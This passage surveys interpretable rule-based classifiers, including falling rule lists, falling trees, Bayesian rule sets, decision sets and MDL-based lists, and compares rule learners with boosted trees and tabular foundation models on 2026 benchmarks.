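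*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a faster way to enumerate near-optimal decision trees, of which rule lists are a special case. At each possible split, PRAXIS runs a quick heuristic on both branches to estimate the lowest score each could reach. If the two estimates add up to more than the allowed score, it drops the split. The heuristic may overestimate, so PRAXIS can miss some trees, but in the main comparison with exact methods it recovered more than 98% of the near-optimal trees on average on every dataset. On customer data with 472 conditions, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours.

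A change to the pruning rule guarantees that the search finds every rule list within the limits. Every split in a rule list has at least one branch that ends immediately in a prediction. The modified search therefore drops a split only if the lower of the two branches' scores, plus the smallest possible penalty for the other branch, exceeds the allowed score. The output also includes trees of other shapes. The weaker pruning makes the search slower. On one set of customer data, it took 766 seconds with the simplest heuristic, while ordinary PRAXIS took 19.

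The researchers ran this search on eight datasets, with *C* = 0.01 for each end point of a tree, and found, as mentioned earlier, that three had no rule list within 10% of a greedy decision tree's score. The paper's text lists customer churn as one of the three, but its results table shows zeros for bike rentals, chess endgames and forest cover, and the search returned 2.7 million trees for churn. "Churn" in the text is probably a slip for "Chess".

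A rule list can thus be optimal and still clearly worse than a tree built by a simple greedy algorithm. The test was demanding, though, because its lists had at most five rules with one condition each. Such a list has six end points, while a tree of the same depth can have 32. Longer lists, or rules with two conditions, might have come within 10% on some of the three datasets. The margin is also relative, so if the greedy tree scored 0.20, a list that scored 0.23 would count as a failure.

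### Why different folds give different lists

Near-ties also explain why cross-validation often produces a different list in each fold. Yang and colleagues' lists for the telecom customers differed across folds but had similar accuracy. Their random search could have caused some of the differences, but it can't explain differences between CORELS lists, because CORELS finds the optimum for each training set.

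Its lists for the arrest data still vary. In seven of ten folds, Angelino and colleagues got the familiar three rules, with 21 to 22 as the age band in the second. In the other three folds, the list also had a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. With *C* = 0.005 and 6,217 training examples, an extra rule is added only if it removes more than 31 errors. This one evidently removes close to that number, so whether it appears depends on which tenth of the data is left out.

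Some folds had the same rules in a different order, but this variation has no effect on the predictions, because each of these rules predicts an arrest and the default predicts no arrest.

Other changes reflect sampling noise. Suppose two lists disagree about 200 people and are equally accurate in the long run. On a fresh sample of the same size, the difference between their error counts has a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200), so either list could easily make 20 fewer errors than the other. Each list could therefore be correctly certified as optimal on a different sample.

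Fewer candidate rules and a higher penalty leave less room for such swaps. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten folds. With smaller penalties, the lists grew longer and varied more. Someone who plans to publish a list can refit it on each fold and count how often each rule reappears. A rule that appears in three folds out of ten may still be useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that the group it describes is special. The choice among near-tied lists is also open to abuse, so it helps to fix the criteria before looking at the lists.

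## Choosing between ordered lists, falling lists and unordered rule sets

Two lists with nearly the same score can differ greatly in usefulness. A hospital that can follow up only a few patients needs the riskiest ones at the top of the list, while a doctor who has to justify one decision needs a rule that makes sense without the rules above it. Other rule forms build these needs into the model, usually with some loss of accuracy.

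### When the highest-risk cases must come first

An ordinary rule list can put its groups in any order. The Titanic list begins with adult men, the group least likely to survive, and doesn't reach the most likely survivors until the third rule. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) introduced lists in which the probability of the outcome must fall from each rule to the next. Its list for 961 breast masses starts with masses of irregular shape in patients aged 60 or over, 85% of which were malignant. The second rule covers the remaining masses with spiky margins in patients aged 45 or over, 78% of which were malignant. A doctor who only wants the most urgent cases can stop after a rule or two. Four more rules follow, and the default for masses that match none of the rules is 10%.

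Wang and Rudin enforce the order by building up the odds from the bottom of the list. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The default rule has odds *K*, and each rule multiplies the odds of the one below it by a factor γ that is never less than 1:

odds of rule *j* = *K* × γⱼ × γⱼ₊₁ × … × γₘ

where *m* is the number of rules. Suppose a list has two rules and *K* is 1/9, a risk of 10%. If γ₂ is 3, the second rule has odds of 1/3, or 25%. If γ₁ is 6, the first rule has odds of 2, or 67%. No choice of factors can make the risk rise. If the training data show a higher risk in the lower of two groups, the nearest the model can get is a factor of 1, which gives both groups the same risk and a poor fit, so the search has a reason to reorder them.

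The number of rules has a Poisson prior, as in Bayesian Rule Lists. Each γ has a gamma prior cut off below 1, and *K* has an ordinary gamma prior. To find the most probable list, Wang and Rudin use *simulated annealing*, a random search with a temperature that controls how readily it accepts a worse list. Each step swaps two rules, replaces one, adds one or removes one, then finds the best *K* and γs for the new list. On real data they used a temperature of 1, at which the search has a 50% chance of accepting a list half as probable as the current one. Runs of 5,000 steps took 35 to 102 seconds.

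Users who want the whole posterior can sample it instead. Wang and Rudin add two hidden variables per patient, which leave the model unchanged but allow each γ to be drawn from a standard distribution. They alternate these draws with random changes to the rules. Their formula for drawing γ omits the cut-off at 1, but an implementation has to include it, or some sampled lists will violate the falling order.

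In predicting which of 7,944 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the falling list reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest. The first rule in the list fitted to all the data covers patients who have bed sores and have missed appointments, 33% of whom returned. By the published counts, the top three rules cover 17% of the patients and 56% of the readmissions. The gap was larger on four public datasets, where the falling list's AUC was between 0.03 and 0.06 below that of the best competitor.

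Taking rules from another learner and sorting them by risk is a poor substitute for learning a falling list. Wang and Rudin tried this with rules from nFoil, a logic-based learner, and the AUC was lower than the falling list's on four of five datasets and equal on the fifth. On the breast mass dataset, it was 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the falling list. The nFoil rules were chosen for another purpose, and there were far fewer of them.

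### Falling lists for a yes-or-no decision

The Bayesian version can't treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, replaced the posterior with a score that can:

score = (*w* × missed positives + false alarms) / *n* + *C* × number of rules

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *w* is the loss from a missed positive relative to a false alarm, and *C* is a penalty per rule, as in CORELS. The share of positives must still decrease from each rule to the next. If a share *p* of the people captured by a rule are positive, predicting "no" gives an average loss of *wp* per person and predicting "yes" gives 1 − *p*, so the list should predict "yes" whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*).

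Every rule in the best list, apart from the default, therefore has a share of positives above 1/(1 + *w*). Rules below that threshold would all predict "no", and merging them into the default removes their penalties. With *w* = 7, the threshold is 12.5%, and the readmission list would lose its two lowest rules, which have risks of 6% and 4%. This version therefore suits a single decision, such as whom to call back, while the Bayesian version is better for sorting everyone into risk groups.

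The falling order also helps the search. The search in CORELS must allow for the rest of a list being perfect. The rest of a falling list can't be perfect, because no later rule may have a higher share of positives than the last one. Suppose the last rule captured a group that was half positive, 100 positives and 900 negatives remain, and *w* is 5. A further rule that captures all 100 positives must also capture at least 100 negatives, which adds 100 plus the rule's penalty to the score. Predicting "no" for everyone left would add 500, and predicting "yes" would add 900. Chen and Rudin prove that no other ending can add less than the smallest of these three amounts, so the search can discard any beginning whose errors so far, plus that minimum, exceed the lowest score found.

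Their algorithm builds many lists, choosing each rule at random from the candidates that pass such checks, and keeps the best list, but it does not prove that this list is optimal. On a bank's marketing data, with 45,211 clients and 276 candidate rules, the checks usually left fewer than 60 candidates at each step. The algorithm also tended to reach a lower weighted training error sooner than the Bayesian search, though that search was not designed to minimise this error. On test data, its trade-off between hits and false alarms was close to that of random forests, boosted trees and RIPPER.

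A strict falling order can rule out a list because of sampling noise. Chen and Rudin give an example with 14 positives and five negatives. A rule that captures eight positives and three negatives has 73% positives, but the cases left for the default have 75%, so the strict version rejects the rule. Their "softly falling" version allows such lists but penalises each rise in proportion to its size. For each line, it prints the lowest share of positives up to that point, here 73% for both lines. The printed risk can therefore be lower than the observed one, and a user should check by how much.

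### Letting the path branch

Every patient who reaches the fifth rule of a list has matched none of the first four rules. A tree can split older patients by diabetes status and younger ones by smoking status, but a list with one condition per rule must apply the same test to everyone who remains. Rules with two conditions help if the mining step found the right pairs.

*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) keeps the falling order but lets the path branch. Where one answer ends in a prediction and the other leads to more questions, the group that stops must have at least as high a risk as every group further down. If both answers lead to more questions, neither branch limits the risks in the other. A falling tree can therefore have a group with 90% risk in one branch and a group with 30% risk at the same depth in another, so it does not rank everyone from top to bottom as a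 falling list does.

The score is the share of errors plus a penalty μ for each question after which both branches continue. With μ = 0.01, such a question must prevent errors on more than 1% of the training data to be worthwhile. With μ = 1 it never is, and every tree is a falling list with one condition per rule. Limits on depth and on the size of the smallest group keep the trees short. The algorithm, GRAVITree, finds the best arrangement of thresholds without mined rules and returns all the near-optimal falling trees, apart from small approximations in how it stores intermediate results. It drops any split that would leave a group with a higher share of positives than the last group that stopped, because at least one leaf below the new group must have a share at least as high as that group's. It took less than a minute on 19 of 22 datasets, but 38 minutes on a set of credit applications.

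The table gives test error and the average number of questions for a positive case, on four of the datasets. The unconstrained trees come from an exact search with no falling order.

| Dataset | Falling list | Falling tree | Unconstrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 29.0%, 2.4 questions | 20.4%, 3.4 | 22.7%, 2.9 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 34.9%, 3.1 | 33.1%, 3.0 | 33.0%, 2.7 |
| Car evaluation | 37.6%, 1.1 | 14.1%, 2.1 | 14.1%, 2.0 |
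| Mushrooms | 5.3%, 1.4 | 3.0%, 2.5 | 0.7%, 3.6 |

Falling trees had a lower error than falling lists on 18 of 21 datasets, but needed more questions per positive case on 20 of them. The median was about two questions for falling lists and three for falling trees. Compared with unconstrained trees, falling trees needed fewer questions on 16 of 22 datasets but had a higher error on 15.

The lists in this comparison had only one condition per rule, which puts them at a disadvantage. Babbar and colleagues also ran an extension of Chen and Rudin's algorithm that allows up to two conditions per rule. The falling trees still had lower error than these longer-rule lists on 18 of 21 datasets, though the two sets of results come from separate runs.

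A model with lower error can still miss more positive cases. The trees missed a smaller share of positives than the lists on ten datasets and a larger share on ten. On the Adult data, the falling lists missed 9% of positives and the trees 21%. A low number of questions can also be misleading. On one artificial dataset, the lists averaged 0.47 questions because many of them predicted "no" without using any questions, and they missed 94% of the positives.

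In a case study of deaths in intensive care, with equal numbers of deaths and survivals, the best falling list correctly predicted the outcome for 66% of test patients, and the best tree, which had two branching questions, did so for 71%. Boosted trees reached 73% with the same true-or-false conditions and 78% with the original measurements. Restricting the model to a single path therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, as did using fixed thresholds, though these figures come from one split of the data.

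### When each rule must stand on its own

Each rule in a rule set means the same thing regardless of its position, unlike a rule in a list. The simplest rule sets have rules for one label only, and predict positive if any rule applies and negative otherwise. The Broward County list already works this way, since all three of its rules predict an arrest. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning such sets, called Bayesian Rule Sets. In one of its examples, the rule set predicts that a driver will accept a coffee-house coupon if they visit coffee houses at least monthly and either have no urgent destination and no children in the car, or have a whole day before the coupon expires.

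Wang and colleagues offer two priors for rule sets. The Beta-Binomial prior groups candidate rules into pools by their number of conditions. Every rule in a pool has the same unknown probability of entering the set, and that probability has a Beta distribution. In their simulations, the parameters of this distribution are 1 and the size of the pool. For a pool of 100 rules, the prior probability of including none of them is 1/2, and the prior probability of including only one particular rule is 1/398. The data must therefore be at least 199 times as likely with that rule as without it before the rule is worth including.

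The Poisson prior draws the number of rules and their lengths from Poisson distributions with parameters λ and η, much as Bayesian Rule Lists do. It then fills each rule with randomly chosen features and a random value for each. A rule's prior probability depends on how many features and values the table has, so mining more candidate rules doesn't change it.

A rule list has a separate probability for each rule, but a Bayesian rule set has only two: the chance that a covered case is positive and the chance that an uncovered case is negative. It therefore gives all covered patients the same estimated risk. Both probabilities have Beta priors, and averaging over the probabilities gives a likelihood that depends only on the counts of right and wrong predictions among covered and uncovered cases.

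Its search uses the errors of the current set:

1. Pick a random training example that the set gets wrong.
2. If it is a positive that no rule covers, add a rule that covers it, or put one in place of an existing rule.
3. If it is a negative that some rule covers, remove or replace a rule that covers it.
4. Choose among the possible rules at random with a fixed probability. Otherwise, take the one that gives the set the highest precision, meaning the share of covered cases that are positive.
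5. Accept or reject the new set by simulated annealing.

In the published notation, step 3 removes a rule that the example does *not* satisfy, which would leave the error in place. This must be a mistake, and code that copies it will search badly.

Wang and colleagues mine candidate rules from the positive examples only, so a condition that is rare overall but common among positives can survive. They also allow negated conditions. One of their advertising datasets produced a million candidates with a minimum support of 5% and up to three conditions per rule. When there are this many, they keep only the few thousand that best separate the labels. They also prove a minimum support for any rule in the most probable rule set. This minimum rises as the search finds better sets, and the search drops candidates that fall below it.

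In simulations where the candidates included the 20 true rules, the search nearly always recovered them or an equivalent set. When Wang and colleagues had to mine the candidates from the data and limit their length, the learned sets had about 12 rules instead of 20 and were slightly less accurate. The loss in accuracy grew with the number of features but not with the number of examples. They conclude that restricting the model to a few short rules reduces accuracy, but that the search itself loses little.

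### Rule sets with several labels

A set with rules for one label gives no reason for the other. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, allow rules for every label and choose them with a score that rewards:

- small size, the number of rules;
- short length, the number of conditions in each rule;
- little overlap, the number of examples that satisfy two rules at once;
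- wide coverage, so that rules reach the whole dataset and every label, including rare ones;
- accuracy, measured by the precision and recall of the rules (recall is the share of a label's cases that a rule covers).

The user sets the weights of these terms. Finding the highest-scoring set is computationally hard, but the score is *submodular*, meaning that a rule adds less to it the more rules the set already has. For such scores, a known algorithm returns a set that scores at least two-fifths as high as the best set of mined rules. This guarantee is far weaker than a certificate from CORELS, and it applies to the combined score, not to accuracy alone.

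Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, school dropout and bail decisions. It was more accurate than Bayesian rule lists and close to random forests. In a user study (described in a later section), people also understood the sets better than lists. However, Filip and Kliegr call the method relatively computationally intensive in *PyIDS* and offer a version that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

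A more serious concern is that the rules may leave most cases to the default label. In the original experiments, between 14% and 22% of cases either satisfied no rule or needed a tie-break. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, ran the method on ten public datasets and two on Alzheimer's disease, and on average its rules covered only 35% of test cases. The other 65% received the default label, and the people concerned would get no reason beyond "no rule applied". Antony and colleagues took their candidate rules from ensembles of trees, which may account for part of the difference. RIPPER's rules covered 31%, but this is less of a fault because RIPPER leaves one label to the default by design.

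The GraphRules algorithm aims to cover as many examples as possible, subject to a minimum accuracy for each rule and limits on the number of conditions, the number of rules, and the overlap between any two rules. It repeatedly selects the candidate rule that covers the most examples and drops those that overlap it too much. Its average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of Interpretable Decision Sets, with competitive accuracy.

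Their theorem on how close the algorithm comes to the maximum coverage does not hold in general. Suppose one candidate rule covers 11 people, and 11 other candidates each cover ten people, including a different one of those 11. With an overlap limit of 5% and room for 11 rules, the algorithm takes the largest candidate and drops the rest, so it covers 11 people. The other candidates together cover 110, and the theorem guarantees at least 51. Anyone using a rule set with several labels should therefore measure its coverage on held-out data and report it with the accuracy.

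### Two rules that disagree

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients had a stroke. Of the 250 with high blood pressure, 150 had a stroke. Of the 400 who exercise daily, 360 did not have a stroke. Fifty patients have high blood pressure and exercise daily, and 20 of them had a stroke. A new patient also has high blood pressure and exercises daily.

In an ordinary rule list, the first rule that matches a patient determines the prediction. If a patient matches both the blood-pressure rule and the exercise rule, the predicted risk is 60% when the blood-pressure rule comes first and 10% when the exercise rule does, although the observed risk for such patients is 40%. The learner either picks the order that works best for the list as a whole or adds a rule for patients who match both.

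A falling list has to put blood pressure first, so it gives the patient a risk of 60%. The exercise rule can't come next, because the remaining patients who exercise have a risk of 5.7% and the rest have 7.5%, so the risk would rise at the default. The list can instead use the negation, "doesn't exercise daily", with a risk of 7.5%, followed by a default of 5.7%.

Bayesian Rule Sets has no rules for "no stroke", so the conflict becomes a choice between "high blood pressure" and the narrower "high blood pressure and no daily exercise". The narrower rule makes 140 errors and the broader one 150. With weak pseudo-counts of 2 for right predictions and 1 for wrong ones, the broader rule still has a log likelihood about 15 higher, so the prediction for the patient is positive. With the 1,000 and 1 that Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, the narrower rule's log likelihood is about 13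 higher, so the prediction is negative. With this second pair, predictions are expected to be almost always right, so the broader rule's extra errors lower its likelihood more.

Interpretable Decision Sets can contain both rules. When a patient matches both, Lakkaraju and colleagues break the tie by using the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. The blood-pressure rule has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, for an F1 of 0.67. The exercise rule has 90% and 45%, for an F1 of 0.60. The model therefore predicts a stroke for patients who match both rules, even though most of them had none. Antony and colleagues mention using the most accurate rule instead, which would reverse the prediction. The tie-break is part of the model, so anyone who publishes the rules has to publish it too.

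### Many classes, or no prior to tune

Falling lists and Bayesian Rule Sets handle only two labels. To distinguish six diseases with Bayesian Rule Sets, a user would have to learn six sets, one for each disease against the rest, and decide which disease to predict when a patient matches more than one set. A single list is enough if each of its rules gives a probability for every class. Classy, the greedy learner from *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, builds such lists and has no λ, η or *C* to set.

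It relies on the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset whose features they already have. The sender first transmits a rule list, then the labels, encoded with the list's probabilities. The best list makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of the list + length of the labels given the list

An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*. Minimising the total code length is therefore the same as maximising prior × likelihood, where the code for lists defines the prior. A rule that takes 8.2 bits to encode has a prior probability of about 1 in 300.

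In the stroke example, the labels take 722 bits without any rules. The blood-pressure rule cuts this to 508 bits, and the exercise rule alone would cut it to 690, so blood pressure goes first. Adding the exercise rule below it saves only another 0.7 bits. Picking a rule from 300 candidates costs 8.2 bits, so the message would get longer and the rule stays out. (These figures leave out the cost of sending the probabilities themselves, which would only strengthen the case against the extra rule.)

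Classy predicted about as well as other interpretable classifiers, although the researchers tuned the others and not Classy. Lists that compressed the data more also tended to be more accurate. Classy still has a prior, but the designers of the code fixed it, so a user who finds the list too long cannot set a preferred length. In a list with many classes, some may also appear only far down, described by what they are not. Lakkaraju and colleagues see this as a serious problem for experts who want an equally good description of every class. A rule set with several labels is the better choice for these experts.

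| What the user needs | Form | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest accurate model for two labels | Ordinary rule list | Later rules depend on earlier ones |
| Everyone sorted into risk groups | Bayesian falling list (Wang and Rudin) | AUC up to 0.06 below the best competitor |
| Riskiest first, with unequal costs of error | Optimised falling list (Chen and Rudin) | No rules for low-risk groups |
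| Riskiest first, where a list is too inaccurate | Falling tree (Babbar and colleagues) | About one more question per positive case, and no single ranking |
| Reasons for one label | Bayesian Rule Sets (Wang and colleagues) | No ranking, and no reasons for negatives |
| A separate description of each class | Interpretable Decision Sets (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | Tie-breaks, weights to set, and possibly low coverage |
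| Many classes and no tuning | Description-length list (Classy) | Greedy search, and no control over length |

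## Measuring the accuracy gap to neural networks on tables

Researchers can test Rudin's 2018 claim that transparent models lose little accuracy on tables by running a rule learner and a neural network on the same datasets. The result depends on the network, the datasets and the scoring metric, all of which have changed since 2018.

### What a fair comparison needs

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating with new methods, has a good protocol to copy. Every method gets the same training and test splits. The benchmark repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, because chance matters more when the test set is small, and three times on larger datasets.

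Each method with settings to tune gets one default configuration and 200 random ones, with up to an hour for each. Cross-validation within the training data selects the best configuration. If one method gets more tuning than another, the measured accuracy gap partly reflects that difference. For a rule list, the settings to tune include the number of thresholds per feature, the minimum support and the penalty for length.

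The scores should cover predicted probabilities as well as predicted labels. TabArena uses AUC for tasks with two labels and *log-loss* for tasks with more. Log-loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true label, so lower is better. A case scores 0.22 if the model gave the true label a probability of 80%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

The datasets need checking too. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images, data generated by a fixed formula, and data for which a random split makes no sense. By their count, only nine of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, an older and widely used collection, meet their criteria.

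### How the opponent changed

A comparison can meet all these conditions and still mislead if the competing model is out of date. For years the strongest models on tables were *gradient-boosted trees*, which sum many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as having dominated the field for decades, with neural networks catching up only recently. When TabArena opened in 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat boosted trees, provided that the user tuned the networks and averaged several configurations.

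They also found that *tabular foundation models* did best on small datasets. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained neural network that predicts on a new table by reading its labelled rows, without being retrained. TabAbax, the model that Cheng and colleagues built, works like this:

1. Convert each number into a set of sine and cosine values, and add the known label to every cell of a training row.
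2. Compare values down each column, then across each row, and do both again.
3. Compress each row into one vector.
4. Compare each new row with the labelled rows in 12 further layers, and output a probability for each label.

Cheng and colleagues trained the network's weights, about 29 million of them, beforehand on artificial tables. A prediction depends on all those weights and potentially on every labelled row, so nobody can follow it by hand.

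TabArena ranks methods by *Elo* rating, a system best known from chess. If two methods have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should beat the second on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The scale sets a random forest with default settings to 1,000. These are ratings from October 2026 on TabArena's 38 classification datasets, as Cheng and colleagues reproduce them:

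| Method | Kind | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,920 | 6% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,845 | 9% |
| RealMLP | Network trained on each table | 1,464 | 18% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 19% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,365 | 20% |
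| Explainable boosting machine | Sum of readable curves | 1,302 | 22% |
| Random forest, tuned | Average of trees | 1,185 | 25% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 1,070 | 32% |

The foundation models ran with default settings, while every other method ran with tuning and averaging. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) computes a separate contribution to the score for each feature and for some pairs of features, and a user can plot each contribution. None of the 99 entries is a rule list.

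LimiX-2 should beat LightGBM on about 95% of datasets and an EBM on 97%. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset. The order at the top is uncertain, since the 95% interval for LimiX-2's Elo runs from about 1,850 to 2,065, but boosted trees are far below that range.

The lead is smaller on BeyondArena, a harder collection of 142 datasets. Some of its tests use rows from a later period than the training data or from new groups, as when a model is applied to patients from another hospital. On its classification datasets, Kumo-Tabular leads the best boosted trees by 236 points, compared with 504 on TabArena, so its expected share of wins falls from 95% to 80%. BeyondArena also has more large datasets, and it's unclear whether their size or the choice of test rows contributes more to the drop. Someone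 who trains on past cases to predict future ones should expect an advantage closer to the one on BeyondArena.

### The benchmark of November 2026

*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of rule learners, covering 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18 and the 38 classification tasks of TabArena. On CC18, tuning was limited to 30 configurations or one hour per fold for each method. On TabArena, methods ran with default settings, and the figures for most standard classifiers come from TabArena itself. The score on CC18 is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

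| Method | Macro-F1, CC18 | AUC, TabArena | Log-loss, TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 78.8 | 0.850 | 0.267 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 77.9 | 0.844 | 0.299 |
| Random forest | 77.8 | 0.828 | 0.325 |
| FLARE (about 270 rules) | 77.7 | 0.825 | 0.348 |
| RuleFit | 74.4 | 0.817 | 0.461 |
| FLARE (about 33 rules) | 74.0 | 0.794 | 0.379 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 0.817 | 0.396 |
| CART | 73.5 | 0.668 | 4.215 |
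| RRL | 70.0 | 0.767 | 0.991 |
| Classy | 68.6 | 0.654 | labels only |
| RIPPER | 66.6 | 0.654 | labels only |
| CORELS | 65.9 | 0.613 | labels only |
| NeuRules | 65.8 | 0.739 | 0.462 |

FLARE is the researchers' own method, so they had an interest in it doing well. The classic rule lists and NeuRules, a rule list trained like a neural network, score 10 to 13 points below CatBoost, and below logistic regression too. Several features of the set-up make this gap look larger than it is, which weakens it as evidence against the claim that the trade-off is a myth.

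The AUC figures are the clearest case. CORELS, Classy and RIPPER output only labels in this test, which throws away any ranking within the people who get the same label. Suppose a list sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Rule | Positive | Negative | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Second rule | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Default | 50 | 550 | 8% |

The list's AUC is 0.75 if it outputs these risks, but 0.63 if the same rules output only "yes" for the first group and "no" for the other two. NeuRules outputs probabilities and has an AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.613 for CORELS, even though their macro-F1 scores are almost the same. The form of the output could therefore account for half of the AUC gap between CORELS and CatBoost.

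Macro-F1 causes a different problem because it penalises models that neglect rare labels. If 10% of cases are positive, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 47. The tuning for boosted trees, random forests, CART and logistic regression included an option to give rare labels extra weight. The tuning for CORELS, Classy, RIPPER and NeuRules did not, and CORELS minimises the plain error rate. A user who cares about a rare outcome can reweight or resample the training data, as Angelino and colleagues did for the police stops.

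CORELS had further disadvantages. It handles only two labels, so for datasets with more, the researchers trained one list per label and needed a tie-break when several lists fired or none did. They also stopped its search after 100,000 iterations, compared with 28 million prefixes in the certified run on the arrest data, so many of the benchmark's lists were probably never proved optimal. CORELS finished only 34 of the 42 CC18 datasets, and its average covers only those.

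The test did not include Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, whose 2017 comparisons did not include neural networks. The method might score better than CORELS, at least for probabilities, because its pseudo-counts avoid risks of exactly 0 or 1. CART's log-loss was 4.2 because a leaf with only one label gives the other label a probability of zero, and log-loss penalizes this heavily when the other label is correct.

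The gap between a rule list and the best neural networks of 2026 is, however, wider than the table suggests. The published comparison includes no foundation model, so CatBoost stands in for the strongest competitor. On TabArena's classification tasks, the best method on each dataset had about 20% less error than CatBoost with default settings. That reduction would raise an AUC of 0.85 to roughly 0.88.

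An earlier test found a somewhat smaller gap. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) measured plain accuracy on 30 smaller datasets. NeuRules reached 79.3% with an average of 19 rules. A neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty reached 84.7%, and a random forest reached 86.6%. NeuRules therefore trailed the forest by 7 points of accuracy, compared with 12 points of macro-F1 on CC18. SamRuLe's near-optimal lists reached 70.5% with 15 rules. Logistic regression, at 81.1%, again beat both kinds of list.

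### Training rules like a neural network

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. The algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Rules are hard to learn this way. Suppose a rule includes the condition "diabetic" whenever that condition's weight is above 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.41 changes no prediction, so the calculated effect is zero and the algorithm doesn't move the weight.

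RRL, a learner from 2021, gets round this with *gradient grafting*. It runs two versions of the model side by side, one with strict rules and one in which a condition can be partly included. The error comes from the strict version, and the direction for each weight comes from the smooth one:

change in error per unit of weight ≈ (∂*L*/∂*y*) × (∂*ŷ*/∂*w*)

Here *L* is the error, *y* the strict model's output, *ŷ* the smooth model's output and *w* the weight. In the example, if the strict model fails to predict a stroke, the first factor indicates that the output should be higher. The second indicates whether giving "diabetic" slightly more weight would raise or lower the smooth output for that patient, so the weight can start moving towards or away from 0.5.

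RRL's performance depends heavily on how it passes the gradient. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez replaced grafting with a common alternative, RRL's macro-F1 on CC18 fell from 67 to 31 because on most datasets the model stopped learning and predicted a single label.

NeuRules learns an ordered rule list. It treats the thresholds, the choice of conditions in each rule and the order of the rules as smooth quantities, trains them together, and gradually sharpens them until they become ordinary yes-or-no rules. It therefore doesn't need thresholds fixed beforehand, and it learns the order from the data without searching over sequences of mined candidates.

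These ideas solve a training problem but haven't closed the accuracy gap. RRL was the best of the gradient-trained rule learners that others had published, but it was still 3.5 points behind CART, a greedy tree from 1984. NeuRules matched CORELS on macro-F1. It took a median of 35 seconds per fold, compared with 0.2 seconds for XGBoost, although NeuRules may use a graphics processor and XGBoost ran on one processor thread.

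### Letting many rules vote

RuleFit, from 2008, combines rules instead of letting one rule decide each case. It treats each rule as a true-or-false feature and fits a linear model to the rules and the original features together, so every rule that applies adds its weight to the model's output. On CC18 it scored 74.4 but used 378 rules on average, partly because datasets with several labels need one model per label.

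FLARE, short for Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence, also adds up rules. The score of label *c* for a case *x* is

*s*_c(*x*) = *b*_c + Σᵣ *w*ᵣ_c *T*ᵣ(*x*)

where *b*_c is a starting value, *w*ᵣ_c is the number of points that rule *r* gives to label *c*, and *T*ᵣ(*x*) is the degree to which the rule holds, from 0 to 1. The model predicts the label with the highest score. Points can be negative, and one rule can give points to every label.

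The degrees come from *fuzzy* conditions, which can be partly true. FLARE divides each numeric feature into overlapping bands, seven by default. A person of 27 might count as 0.92 "young" and 0.08 "young adult", and the degrees for neighbouring bands add up to 1. A rule's degree is the product of its conditions' degrees. Training adjusts the edges of the bands together with the rest of the model and chooses the conditions by gradient grafting.

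Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez work through the example of a 27-year-old woman in the Adult income data who has never married, has a master's degree and works 40 hours a week. Positive points count towards a prediction that her income is $50,000 or less.

| Rule | Points | Degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.13 |
| Relationship is "not in family" | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
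| Age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Young or younger, never married, and hours fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
| The other 29 rules | | | about +0.5 |
| Total | | | +2.85 |

The total is above zero, so the model predicts the lower income. A reader can check every step, but doing so takes much more work than finding the first rule that applies. Age appears in several rules, so no single rule shows its whole effect.

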